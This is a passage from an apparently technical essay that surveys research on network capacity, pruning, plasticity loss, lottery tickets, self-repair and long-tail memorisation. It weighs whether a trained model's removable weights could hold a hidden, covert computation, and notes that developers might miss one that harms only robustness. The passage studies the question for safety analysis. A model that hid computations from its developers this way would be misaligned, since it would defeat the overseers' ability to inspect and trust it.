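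When every fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per weight across a wide range of depths and widths, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, the figure fell to about 1 bit. When only one token in eight came from the biographies containing the facts and the rest was irrelevant text, models stored about a twentieth as much of the useful knowledge after 100 appearances. After 1,000 appearances, the irrelevant text reduced storage only by a factor of 1.3. A trained model may therefore have unused storage that more repetition would fill, but a covert computation might need a similarly persistent training signal to use it.

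Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries log₂(2,048) = 11 bits, so a sequence contains 704 bits, and no general rule can help a model predict it. They measured how much of a sequence a model had memorised by subtracting the number of bits needed to encode it using the trained model's predictions from 704.

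As Morris and colleagues added sequences, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. One model with 6.86 million weights memorised about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. They regard such figures as lower limits on capacity, since gradient descent may miss better solutions. Their 3.6 bits per weight is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's figure, but the two studies used different data, training and counting methods. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' work suggests a lower figure for image classifiers. In one experiment, a network with 8-bit weights fitted one randomly labelled image for every four weights. Each label was chosen from ten equally likely classes and so carried about 3.3 bits, which gives about 0.8 bits per weight. This experiment set a stricter requirement, that the network get every label right.

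These experiments also provide direct evidence that a network can be compressible without having spare capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li took models that had reached the limit of 2 bits of knowledge per weight and rounded their 16-bit weights to 8 bits. This halved the size of each file but removed almost none of the knowledge, even though the models already held as many facts as the training method could store in them. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the stored knowledge to about 0.7 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models at different precisions. Doubling the size of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised average storage only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so training made little use of the extra precision.

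Ordinary language models also have plenty of useful material to fill any free storage. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights whose training text takes up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly one part in 2,000. This comparison exaggerates the shortage, because text is repetitive and a model can learn general patterns instead of exact wording. In Morris and colleagues' experiments on real text, models memorised individual passages until their storage was nearly full. With larger training sets, they memorised less and relied more on general patterns. This suggests that storage is scarce in normal training, at least for facts. The experiments don't show how much room a computation would need, since a short procedure might take few bits but require particular connections between layers.

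### What a trained network can still learn

All of these storage figures come from fresh starts. A network that has already been through training may be in a better or worse position to learn something else. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with the following quantity:

C = E_f E_x [(g_w′(x) − f(x))²].

Here f is a new target function chosen at random, x is an input, and w′ is the weights the network reaches when it trains on f for a fixed budget, starting from its current weights. The network's output at those weights is g_w′(x). The researchers call C target-fitting capacity, but it is the average squared error that remains after training, so a lower C means the network learns better.

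In one experiment, researchers trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, using the outputs of another network with random weights as targets instead of the real labels. After a fixed amount of training, they replaced the targets with those of a new random network and continued from the current weights, for 30 rounds in all. Most of the networks fitted later targets less well than earlier ones, and small networks deteriorated most. But networks with about a million weights got better at learning new targets. This gives some support to the idea that a large surplus of weights keeps a network able to learn new targets, although a million weights for 1,000 images is an extreme surplus.

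They also tested reinforcement learning systems that played Atari video games. They saved copies of each system during its training, then trained each copy for 50,000 steps to fit random targets. In most games, later copies did modestly worse than earlier ones.

Researchers now usually call this decline "loss of plasticity". Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for it in transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, measured how quickly the copy's loss fell, and then discarded it.

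The larger models at first learned Vietnamese faster with each cycle, presumably because what they had learned from other languages helped. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The decline started after the first cycle in the two smallest models, but only after the seventh in a model with 83 million weights. The researchers summarised the onset as

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83,

where P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token stretches of training. Making a model ten times larger delays the onset by a factor of about 6.7. For a billion weights, the formula gives about 1.8 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that this fits results published in 2025 by Springer and colleagues, in which models with a billion parameters responded less well to further training once their original training exceeded 2 trillion tokens.

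Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained three of the smaller models on a steady mixture of all eight languages, and these eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly too, so constant changes of language are not the only cause of the slowdown. However, the effects were small. The early improvement in the largest model was a little over 1.5 per cent, and differences in how much each language helped with Vietnamese often hid the later decline. Applying the formula to models with many billions of weights also means extrapolating far beyond the largest model tested.

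Some of the models that were losing plasticity developed parts that would look removable. In the model with 53 million weights, more than 95 per cent of the units in one layer became almost inactive compared with the layer's average. Apparently idle units can therefore increase as the ability to learn declines, but this increase was not a reliable sign of the decline. The model with 12 million weights lost the most plasticity, and its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle.

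A network's loss on its original task doesn't reliably predict how much it can be trained to do either. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pre-trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different strengths of weight decay, then trained them further on twelve tasks, including mathematics and reading comprehension. Models pre-trained with decay stronger than the usual 0.1 generally did better after this further training. For one model with a billion parameters, a decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pre-training loss, but 0.3 gave the best results on reasoning tasks after further training.

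Han and colleagues measured performance after further training, so their results combine how easily a model can change with how useful its existing knowledge is. They still show why the starting point matters. Weight decay reduced what Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' image classifiers could fit from a fresh start, but it improved what Han and colleagues' language models could learn later. The networks and tasks differ, but a change in training can apparently lower one kind of capacity and raise another. Compressible networks also need not learn poorly, since Manning-Coe and colleagues found that small networks trained with stronger weight decay were easy to prune.

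All of these tests allow a network to forget its original task, so at best they give an upper limit on its usable spare capacity. Experiments that prune a network and then train the freed weights on something new come closer to measuring that capacity.

### A compressible network that learns slowly

Lyle and colleagues point out that two networks can both output zero for every input yet differ greatly in how easily they learn. This affects the argument from compressibility, as a small calculation shows.

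Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and ten weights. One weight, m, multiplies x₁. The other nine form a chain, so x₂ passes through each in turn, and the network's output is

m·x₁ + (w₁·w₂·…·w₉)·x₂.

The original task is to output x₁, and x₂ is always zero in the original data. Only m affects the loss, which is zero when m = 1. An engineer can therefore remove the other nine weights and reach a compression rate of ten with no rise in loss. For the same reason, the local learning coefficient on this task is ½ however those nine weights are set.

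In version A of the network, the first eight weights of the chain are 1 and the ninth is 0. In version B, all nine are 0.1. Both versions are trained by gradient descent, with a step size of 0.01, on a new task whose examples have x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and a target output of 1. The loss on this task is therefore (w₁·w₂·…·w₉ − 1)².

In version A, the slope for the ninth weight is −2, so the first step raises that weight from 0 to 0.02. The output reaches 0.9 after about 30 steps. In version B, the slope for each weight is about −2 × 10⁻⁸, because it contains the product of the other eight weights. The first step raises each weight by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Learning speeds up as the weights grow, but version B takes about 71 million steps to reach 0.9.

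| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights removable without loss | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Loss on the original task | 0 | 0 |
| First change in the weights of the chain | 0.02, in one weight | 0.0000000002, in each weight |
| Steps until the new output reaches 0.9 | About 30 | About 71 million |

The original loss stays at zero throughout, because the new examples never change m. With a budget of 1,000 steps, only version A has usable slack for this task. With 100 million steps, both versions do. If all nine weights were exactly zero, the network would be just as compressible, but every slope would be zero and it would never learn the task.

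Real networks rarely depend on such a weak chain. Adaptive optimizers take larger steps where slopes are small, and the residual stream lets information bypass each layer. But neither guarantees that a removable part can learn quickly. A pruning test would give the same result for versions A and B.

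## Redundancy that helps training or robustness

Pruning a finished network tests only whether it needs the removed parts now, on the inputs in the test set. The second step of the argument from compressibility, that the network did not need those parts, claims more than this. The removed parts may have helped the network learn, or they may protect it against noise and damage that the test set doesn't include. In either case, a hidden computation that took them over could do harm that a pruning experiment would miss.

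### Small networks that can train alone

A small subnetwork, called a winning ticket, can sometimes learn a task when trained alone, but researchers usually have to train the full network to find one.

The usual method for finding a ticket is iterative magnitude pruning, which, according to *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026), typically removes 20 per cent of the remaining weights in each round. Ten rounds leave 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of the weights, so finding a ticket of that size requires training ten larger networks first. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) reports that rewinding to an early point in training also produces tickets in transformers. However, these tickets start from weights that have already been partly trained in the full network.

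Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, found that the initial values of winning tickets in toy networks were already close to the patterns that the trained network would use to represent features, and that these patterns interfered little with one another. Retraining often put the same family of features in a different row of the weight matrix, which suggests that the individual weights mattered less than the supply of good starting points. If larger networks work the same way, extra weights help by making it more likely that some starting point is already close to a pattern the network can use.

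Researchers have tried to find tickets without training the full network. *No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024) summarises tests that Frankle and colleagues published in 2020 of three popular methods, SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow. When applied before training, all three barely outperformed random pruning, and removing the smallest weights after training worked much better. SNIP and GraSP use the training data to choose weights, but they did no better than SynFlow, which does not use the data. All three methods improved steadily the longer the network was trained before pruning, and they could remove many weights from a fully trained network without reducing its accuracy.

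Later work has not clearly changed this picture. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that tickets exist broadly but finding them in advance is still not practical. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports more promising results from a method that searches for a mask near the start of training. With 99.3 per cent of a ResNet-20's weights removed, the method reached 74.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 7.9 minutes, compared with 68.3 per cent in 95.2 minutes for the usual method with resetting. However, a full ResNet-20 normally scores above 90 per cent, so neither subnetwork matches it at that size.

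Which weights are trained seems to matter less after pre-training. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers works when only a random subset of a pretrained language model's weights is trained, as long as the subset is large enough. But a random subset will include many weights that the model already uses, so this result shows that the model is easy to change but doesn't show that it has spare weights.

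### What the mask has learned

Kumar and colleagues explain why tickets exist but are hard to find early. A mask that someone chooses after training depends on the training data, so the pattern of kept and removed weights is itself something the network has learned. They define an effective parameter count that includes it. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this is

p_eff ≈ (number of remaining weights) + I(mask; data),

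where I is the mutual information, or the number of bits that the mask reveals about the training data.

Suppose two networks each start with a million weights and keep 50,000. In the first, the experimenter chose the mask at random before training, so the mask contains no information about the data and the effective count is about 50,000. In the second, the mask comes from repeated training and pruning. By the formula for a mask's storage size, it can hold up to 0.29 bits per original weight, or 286,000 bits. If all of these bits depended on the data, the effective count would be about 336,000, nearly seven times as high, even though both networks are 95 per cent sparse.

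For the same reason, a brute-force search would not avoid the problem. Someone could try every possible mask on the data and keep the best, without ever training the full network, but the search would put information about the data into the mask. The search would also take far longer than training.

Nobody can calculate this mutual information for a network of realistic size, so Kumar and colleagues used indirect measures. In one set of experiments, they pruned small networks by several methods and measured how much of a noisy training set each could memorise. At the same sparsity, networks from iterative magnitude pruning memorised more than networks pruned before training. The result agrees with the theory, but it does not isolate the effect of the information in the mask, because masks chosen after training might also leave networks that are easier to train.

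If the theory is right, the zeros in a pruned network partly record which connections it does the task better without. Filling those positions with other values could erase some of what the network has learned. This would undermine the third step of the argument, that gradient descent could have set the removed parts to anything without hurting performance.

### Training large and pruning later

*Provable Benefits of Overparameterization in Model Compression* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares training a small model from the start with training a large one and pruning it to the same size. It analyses linear models and random-features models, which apply a fixed random transformation to the input and learn only the final weights. Pruning a large model can give better test accuracy, in some conditions even when the small model is trained on the features already known to be most informative.

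A standard result for linear regression shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 training examples with noisy answers and independent, normally distributed features. Fitting 90 features by least squares adds 90/(100 − 90 − 1) = 10 times the noise variance to the expected squared error. With 1,000 features, many settings of the weights fit the examples exactly, and the one with the smallest weights adds only 100/(1,000 − 100 − 1) ≈ 0.11 times the noise variance. The large model spreads the noise thinly over many weights, and pruning then discards most of it. The large model also shrinks the true signal, which is one reason its total error is not always lower.

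*On the Relationship Between Model Training Dynamics and Early Pruning Periods* reports that, after a point early in training, ResNets trained on CIFAR images could be compressed by up to 90 per cent without significant loss of accuracy. This point often coincided with the change from a "memorization" phase to a "forgetting" phase. The study suggests that a network needs its large capacity for only part of training, although the evidence for this explanation is a correlation.

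Pruning can even improve accuracy on new images, but in tests on standard image datasets, the improvement came from the much longer training that iterative pruning involves, rather than from removing harmful weights. In *Pruning’s Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) repeated the whole procedure without removing any weights, and the resulting networks did at least as well as the best pruned ones. For VGG-16, an image classifier, the unpruned network did at least as well as every pruned version that kept more than 1 per cent of its weights.

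The results changed when Jin and colleagues gave some training images random wrong labels. Pruning now did better than longer training without pruning in 9 of 13 comparisons, and for VGG-16 the gap in test error was between 3.6 and 34.2 percentage points. The full VGG-16 fitted the wrong labels almost as closely as the correct ones. Its loss was only 0.03 to 0.13 higher on the wrong labels, compared with 1.38 to 2.97 higher for the best pruned versions. Training narrower networks from the start had a similar benefit.

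The weights that pruning removed from these noisy-label networks had therefore helped to memorise wrong labels, which lowered the training loss but raised the error on new images. An engineer can improve the network by removing these weights, but a hidden computation that displaced them would raise the training loss, so gradient descent would tend to restore the memorised labels.

### Sparse networks that move their connections

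There is good evidence that a network does not need all its surplus weights at once. In *Parameter Efficient Training of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks by Dynamic Sparse Reparameterization*, Mostafa and Wang (2019) trained image classifiers that stayed sparse throughout. Every few hundred steps, their method removed the weights closest to zero and added the same number of new ones in random empty positions, starting at zero. Layers that had kept more of their weights received more of the new ones.

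The table shows the percentage of ImageNet test images that different versions of ResNet-50 classified correctly. The full network has 25.6 million weights and scored 74.9 per cent. Mostafa and Wang trained the fixed-connection and narrower networks for twice as many passes through the data as the networks with moving connections.

| Method | 80% sparse | 90% sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Train the full network, then prune gradually | 73.2 | 70.3 |
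| Sparse throughout, with moving connections | 73.3 | 71.6 |
| Sparse throughout, with fixed random connections | 71.6 | 67.8 |
| Narrower network of about the same storage size | 72.4 | 70.7 |

Moving the connections worked at least as well as training a large network and pruning it, so a network can match the pruned network's accuracy without ever having the full set of weights. The network trained this way still scored 1.6 to 3.3 points below the full network.

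Mostafa and Wang also retrained the network from its original initial values with the final pattern of connections fixed. On CIFAR-10, it fell well short of the network whose connections had moved during training, so the method's benefit did not come only from finding a good small network. During training, the network tried many more connections than it held at any one time, which may have given it some of the benefit of a larger network. The connections needed to move only early in training, which fits the evidence that networks become prunable early.

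It is less clear how far this applies to language models. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) calls the approach underexplored for them. *Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks* (2025) applied it to two sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, at 40 to 90 per cent sparsity, and its method outperformed other forms of sparse training with moving connections. That comparison does not show that a language model can learn as well without the surplus. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) also studies language models that are sparse throughout training, and stresses that they learn their connections and weights together, whereas a pruned model inherits its connections from a dense one.

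### Smooth functions need more weights

A network can have enough weights to fit its training data but too few to fit it smoothly. The Lipschitz constant measures smoothness as the largest change in a network's output per unit of change in its input. If it is high, a small disturbance to an image may be enough to change the answer. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a "law of robustness" about this, which Kumar and colleagues later extended to pruned networks. Suppose there are n training examples, each consisting of d numbers, and the labels contain some noise. If a network with p weights fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow, then

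Lipschitz constant ≳ √(nd/p),

leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the terms for the amount of noise and the closeness of the fit. The proof requires inputs that vary in many independent directions and weights that are not extremely large.

A network can fit n labels with about n weights, but a smooth fit needs on the order of n × d weights, where d is the number of input dimensions. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so fitting the labels takes about 60,000 weights and fitting them smoothly takes about 47 million. With 60,000 weights, the lower limit on the Lipschitz constant is √784 = 28 times as high as with 47 million. A smooth fit probably needs fewer than 47 million weights in practice, because images of digits do not vary in 784 independent ways.

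Kumar and colleagues' version replaces p with the effective parameter count. Removing 95 per cent of the weights at random before training raises the lower limit by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. If the choice of which weights to keep instead carries as much information about the data as possible, the effective count falls only to about 34 per cent of the original and the limit rises by a factor of about 1.7. A network pruned after training can therefore be smoother than the limit calculated from its remaining weights alone would allow.

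The law gives a minimum number of weights for a smooth fit, but it does not guarantee that a network with enough weights will be smooth. Kumar and colleagues also warn that their result does not cover current language models, which are usually trained on each example once and do not fit the noise in it. They suspect something similar holds for these models but have not proved it.

### Components that compensate for damage

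When researchers disable one component of a language model, later components often change what they do and make up for part of the loss, which looks like another form of robustness. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this "self-repair" in a 7-billion-parameter model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with the same layer's output on other prompts. They then measured the change in the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the model's preferred next token. When they replaced the output of a middle layer, changes elsewhere in the network restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

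McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and had been suggested as the cause. They describe self-repair as an apparent waste of parameters, since the damage it compensates for does not occur when the model is in use. They conjecture that gradient descent sometimes breaks components during training, which would make backups useful at that stage, but they did not test this.

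Later work suggests that much self-repair does not come from spare components. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled individual attention heads while models from several families processed ordinary text. Self-repair was partial and varied greatly from token to token. Normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the model produces its output, restored very roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on that output. Disabling a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains.

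Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier components. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct token's logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Disabling the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3, which looks like repair even though no backup component has become active.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this explanation on true-or-false questions in four language models. They varied the strength λ of an important internal signal from its normal value of 1, through 0, where it no longer distinguishes true from false, to −1, where it is reversed. A dormant backup would do little until the signal had become weak enough to trigger it. Instead, each component's contribution E to the answer followed a nearly straight line,

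E(λ) = a + γλ,

where a and γ are constants for that component. Of 81 components that the signal could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those worked against the signal even in the undamaged model. Ahmad and colleagues had chosen components whose weights link them to words for truth or falsity, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, instead treat the compensating heads as backups that become important once the main heads are gone. When they disabled the main heads and then froze the compensating ones, GPT-2's performance on a name-recall task fell sharply. This result fits both explanations, because if freezing holds a head at its usual output, a head that normally opposes the answer will continue to oppose it after the main heads are disabled.

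Larger models do not necessarily repair themselves better. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models on a similar task, completing a sentence with the right one of two names. They disabled enough heads in each model to remove 0.5 logits of direct support for the correct name. The 410-million-parameter model more than made up for this, and its final margin rose by about 0.05 logits, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost about 0.38 logits.

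Much of the difference came from heads that normally lower the correct name's score. In the smallest model, these heads subtracted about 1.1 logits before any damage, so they had a lot of room to compensate by subtracting less. In the largest, they subtracted only 0.2. The largest model still had useful backup responses spread over many heads, and blocking them increased the damage by about 0.3 logits. When Gupta and colleagues rounded the important heads' weights to 4 bits, the share of the damage that reached the output also rose with size overall, from 55 per cent in the smallest model to 91 per cent in the largest. These results come from a single task, but they count against the assumption that a model with more weights has more backup.

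Self-repair, in which other components compensate for a removed one, can make a component look unnecessary even though the intact model uses it. The compensating components often contribute to the intact model's outputs too, so repurposing them for a hidden computation would change those outputs.

### Occupying the surplus during training

To test directly whether removable weights are free, an experimenter could give them another task during training. They would first train a network normally and record which weights can be pruned at the end. They would then restart from the same initial weights, with the same data in the same order, and assign those weights an unrelated task from the beginning, such as memorising random facts. The design would have to prevent this task's output from interfering with the main task's answers.

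If the network then took longer to reach the same loss, the weights had been helping it learn. If it learned just as fast but performed worse with noisy inputs or damaged components, they had been making it more robust. If neither learning speed nor robustness changed, the weights were spare capacity, at least for that task. Pruning the second network as well would show whether other weights had taken over their function.

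Mostafa and Wang ran a cruder version of this test when they retrained their final pattern of connections, leaving the other positions empty instead of occupying them. The network was less accurate even with twice as much training. But it was an image classifier, and its connections came from sparse training rather than pruning a full network.

None of the language-model studies discussed here ran the full test, though others may have. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with irrelevant text come closest, but they did not identify removable weights and then occupy them.

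If a hidden computation slows learning by occupying redundant weights, gradient descent would tend to repurpose them for the task wherever doing so lowers the loss. This pressure could fade later in training, once the network no longer needs the extra weights. If only robustness suffers, the ordinary training loss might not change, and the hidden computation could occupy the weights without penalty. Developers would then notice the loss of robustness only if they tested the network on disturbed inputs or with damaged components.

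## Capacity that serves rare and difficult inputs

The second step of the argument is that the network did not need the removed parts. Compression experiments usually test this with an average, such as the mean loss over a test set. That average may barely change when a network loses an ability it seldom uses, or one that matters only on long or hard problems. Such abilities may still take up a lot of capacity, and a hidden computation could not use that capacity without damaging them.

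### How an average hides rare circuits

Suppose a language model contains a circuit, a group of weights that together do one job, which helps on one token in 100,000. Perhaps it completes the names of uncommon minerals. Each time, it lowers the loss by 5 nats, which makes the correct token e⁵, or about 148, times as likely. Removing the circuit raises the mean loss by only

5 / 100,000 = 0.00005 nats.

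If an engineer accepts a 0.01 nat increase in loss, which raises perplexity by 1 per cent, they can remove 200 such circuits. At the tolerance of 0.5 nats that Urdshals and colleagues used, the engineer can remove 10,000. A small test set may miss the damage completely, because a given circuit has a 37 per cent chance of never being used in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text.

The same circuit is used often during training. It helps on ten million of a trillion training tokens, which is about 40 tokens per step with a batch size of 4 million. Its effect on the average gradient is small but points in the same direction step after step, so gradient descent can build and maintain the circuit. If a hidden computation took over the circuit's weights, the loss on those tokens would jump, and the gradient would push the weights back.

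The calculation assumes that the circuits are separate and that their effects add up. Real circuits may share weights or interact, as the layers in Su and colleagues' experiments did. A pruning method also won't necessarily pick out rarely used circuits. The example shows only that a network can lose many abilities that training actively supported while its mean loss rises very little.

### Why a long tail requires memorization

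Some kinds of input are so rare that the training data may contain only one example. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a classifier must memorize such examples to get close to the best possible accuracy.

In his model, each class consists of many groups. The class "bird" includes different species photographed from different angles. A few groups are common and a great many are rare, a pattern called a "long tail". The learner often cannot classify a group correctly until it has seen one of its members. In a dataset of n examples, many groups will appear exactly once. Remembering the label of such an example improves accuracy on new images if its group makes up about 1/n of all images, because the group will probably turn up again, but it is almost useless if the group is far rarer. The learner cannot tell from a single example which kind of group it came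 from, so the best policy is to memorize all of these examples, even though many will never be useful.

Feldman measures memorization of a training example by the difference

Pr(correct label when trained with the example) − Pr(correct label when trained without it).

If a network labels an unusual photograph correctly in 95 per cent of training runs that include it and 10 per cent of runs that leave it out, the difference is 85 percentage points. For a photograph of a common type, both figures might be 99 per cent, a difference of zero, because the network can learn the label from similar examples.

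A learner that does not memorize can have a much higher error. Feldman considers 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17 per cent come from groups that appear only once. Each example the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error. If it fits none of the examples from groups that appear only once, its error rises by about 7 percentage points. The task has ten classes, and the lowest achievable error is about 15 per cent.

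A standard test would easily detect a 7-point rise in error, but it could miss part of the same damage. Each forgotten single example adds 0.47/50,000 to the expected error, so a network could forget around 530 of the roughly 8,500 single examples before that error rose by half a percentage point. Feldman also concludes that limiting memorization, including by compressing a model, can reduce accuracy more on less frequent groups than on common ones.

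Differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the network, gives some evidence for the theory. Feldman cites results in which it reduced accuracy from 99.2 to 98 per cent on handwritten digits and from 92.8 to 82.7 per cent on photographs of house numbers. However, the training also adds noise, which could explain some of the decline.

The theory's assumptions limit where it applies. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) calls it unclear whether such results carry over to more typical datasets. The proof concerns classification. A language model may barely store a fact that appears only once in its training data, because repetition mattered so much in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. But memorized examples may help more than Feldman's model allows. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through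 Composition* (2025) proposes that a network can combine rare things it has memorized to handle new cases.

Feldman's argument also helps explain why Jin and colleagues' networks held wrong labels that pruning could remove. A network that memorizes unusual examples cannot always distinguish wrong labels from right ones, so it may have to use some capacity on useless labels in order to hold useful ones.

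### Images on which pruned networks change their answers

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for the images that pruning affects. They trained 30 copies of an image classifier at each level of pruning, each from new random weights, and gradually removed the smallest weights during training. For each test image, they compared the most common answer among the 30 unpruned networks with the most common answer among the 30 pruned ones, and counted the image as affected if the two differed.

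The table gives their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images.

| Compression | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights rounded to 16 bits | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |

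Removing 90 per cent of the weights lowered accuracy by 4 points but changed the most common answer for 10 per cent of the images. A minority of classes lost much more accuracy than the others gained or lost.

Some of these changes probably have nothing to do with compression. Rounding to 16 bits left accuracy almost unchanged yet affected 2,019 images, more than removing 30 per cent of the weights did. When 30 networks are split between two answers, small random differences can change which answer is more common. Comparing two sets of unpruned networks would have shown how often this happens. Chance could also account for some of the affected classes, because about 50 of 1,000 would pass the 5 per cent significance threshold that Hooker and colleagues used. The evidence for selective damage is therefore strong at 70 and 90 per cent pruning but weak at 30 per cent.

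The affected images were harder even for unpruned networks, which classified only 40 per cent of them correctly, compared with 77 per cent of the whole test set. Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images. The participants judged that 44 per cent of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as that between two species of crab, compared with 9 per cent of the others. But 59 per cent of the affected images showed several objects, compared with 40 per cent of the others, and 20 per cent had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9 per cent. Many of the affected images therefore have no single right answer, so the changes in how networks classify them are only partial evidence that pruning removes knowledge of rare cases.

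In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) studied how much of a network can be removed when the images get harder. They repeatedly pruned and retrained image classifiers to find the "prune potential", which is the largest share of weights that could be removed before the error rose by more than half a percentage point. They measured it on ordinary test images and on images with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. The table gives the results of removing the smallest weights, with the last column calculated from the first two.

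| Network | Removable, ordinary images | Removable, corrupted images | Growth in weights that must stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 (CIFAR-10) | 84.9% | 66.7% | 2.2 times |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 98.0% | 80.9% | 9.6 times |
| WRN16-8 (CIFAR-10) | 98.0% | 95.7% | 2.2 times |
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 85.8% | 63.6% | 2.6 times |

These figures are averages over many kinds of corruption, whose effects varied widely. For ResNet20, the prune potential on images with compression artefacts was close to that on ordinary images, but some kinds of random noise reduced it to almost zero. Each pruned network had to match its own unpruned version on the same corrupted images, so the greater difficulty of those images doesn't by itself explain the decline.

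However, the capacity needed for corrupted images depends on training. When Liebenwein and colleagues included nine types of corruption in training and retraining, ResNet20's prune potential returned to about 85 per cent for the training conditions, but it remained lower or erratic for some corruptions left out of training. A small network can evidently handle many corrupted images if its training covers them. The larger network's advantage seems to be that it copes better with disturbances its training did not include, which is closer to robustness than to a store of rare cases.

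### Facts and languages that compression removes

Tests of factual knowledge in language models come closer to the rare-circuit example. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded the numbers passed into each layer's calculations to 4 bits and left the weights unchanged. They gave four models 2,000 factual questions with no text to consult. At each model's best settings, perplexity rose by 6 to 16 per cent in most cases, while the number of correct answers fell by 10 to 23 per cent.

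The lost answers were mostly about obscure facts. Sathyanarayanan and Xu roughly measured how widely known a fact is by counting how many of the other three models could answer the same question. Rounding removed 43 to 51 per cent of the correct answers that no other model could give, but only 6 to 9 per cent of those that all three could give (19 per cent in the smallest model). The gap remained large when they compared answers given with similar confidence, so the models' lower confidence in obscure facts did not explain it.

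In another test, they replaced the rounding error in Llama-3.2-3B with random noise of the same overall size. Perplexity was 8.94 with the noise and 8.84 with rounding, a difference in loss of about 0.01 nats, which is as small as the tolerance in the rare-circuit example. But of the 777 questions that the original model answered correctly, the model got 506 wrong with the noise and 227 wrong with rounding, a difference of 279.

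Nearly any disturbance of the right size removed obscure facts in this experiment, which suggests that the model stores them less robustly than familiar ones. The experiment does not show that obscure facts occupy separate weights that an engineer could cut out. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, found smaller effects from other kinds of quantization. Factual recall usually declined modestly, with larger declines in smaller models, and occasionally improved.

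Pruning can also affect some languages far more than others. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda, a common method that scores weights by their size and the strength of their input signals on sample text. Accuracy on open questions fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

Much of the knowledge that seemed lost was still in the pruned model, because pruning had mostly weakened the preference for the right answer without erasing it. Of the Swahili questions that the original model could answer in both open and multiple-choice form, 39 per cent could be answered only in multiple-choice form after pruning, compared with 12 per cent in English. In these cases, the first token of the right answer had typically fallen from first to third or fourth among the model's predictions. When Wen and colleagues sampled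 ten answers to each question instead of taking the most likely one, pruning reduced the share of questions with at least one right answer only from 57.0 to 56.3 per cent across all nine languages. A single worked example in the prompt reduced the gap in Swahili between the original and pruned models from 23.5 points to 5.5. More of the knowledge may have been lost in Bengali and Telugu, where ten sampled answers included a right one for only 12 per cent of the questions that the pruned model had failed.

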